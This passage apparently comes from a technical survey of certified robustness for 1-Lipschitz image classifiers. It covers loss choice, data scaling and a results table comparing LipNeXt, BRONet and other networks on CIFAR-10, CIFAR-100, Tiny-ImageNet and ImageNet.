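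Béthune and colleagues explain how the choice of loss affects a 1-Lipschitz classifier with two classes. As the loss becomes sharper, the classifier that minimises it approaches maximum accuracy on the training data. A flatter loss is closer to a straight line, and in the limit an extra unit of certified radius reduces the loss by the same amount at every input. Training then maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for misclassified inputs, and may misclassify many inputs near the boundary to gain larger radii elsewhere. Béthune and colleagues prove that a classifier that maximises this average can have an error arbitrarily close to 50% even when the two classes do not overlap.

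These results describe what networks learn from a limited training set, so they don't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable on natural images. More data improves both measures. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert's measurements on CIFAR-10 show that certified robust accuracy rises by about 5% each time the training set doubles. Training for longer on the same images gave diminishing returns.

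### Current certified accuracy

LipNeXt, a 2026 model by Hu and colleagues, has the highest certified accuracies at 36/255. The table compares it with BRONet, using figures from Hu and colleagues and Lai and colleagues. Generated images are training examples produced by a diffusion model.

| Data set | Model | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
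|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
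| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

*LiST*, which appeared later in 2026, reports lower figures for its ResNet-18. With an offset of 3, the network classified 76.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified 63.1% at 36/255.

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, older networks trained for large margins still have higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt when neither uses generated images. Hu and colleagues list 49.0% for AOL, a 136-million-parameter network whose accuracy on unaltered images is only 71.6%. They list 47.1% for SLL-XL, whereas Losch and colleagues list 51.3%, so a difference of a few points between papers may not reflect a difference between methods.

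Generated images have had a much larger effect than recent changes to the loss. In the comparisons of Lai and colleagues, LiResNet certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255 without generated images and 78.1% with four million of them. Switching the second model to the annealing loss did not change this figure and added 1.1 points at 108/255. However, the gain from generated images does not come from the original 50,000 images alone, since Prach and Lampert point out that the generated images were filtered with a model trained on 940 million images.

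Larger networks also need more data. Without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255. Hu and colleagues saw a decline when they scaled up further, which they attribute to overfitting, and used generated images to counter it. On ImageNet, which has far more training images, certified accuracy kept rising up to two billion parameters. Even so, the largest LipNeXt model is only half a point ahead of BRONet at 36/255. BRONet has less than a twentieth of the parameters but used two million generated images.

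A separate LipNeXt model, trained for ε = 1 on ImageNet, certified 22.4% of test images at that radius, compared with 14.2% for a LiResNet with 51 million parameters. This LipNeXt model also has two billion parameters and used no generated images. Certification at ε = 1 requires a margin about seven times as large as at 36/255, and the model's accuracy on unaltered images is 16 points lower than that of the model trained for 36/255.
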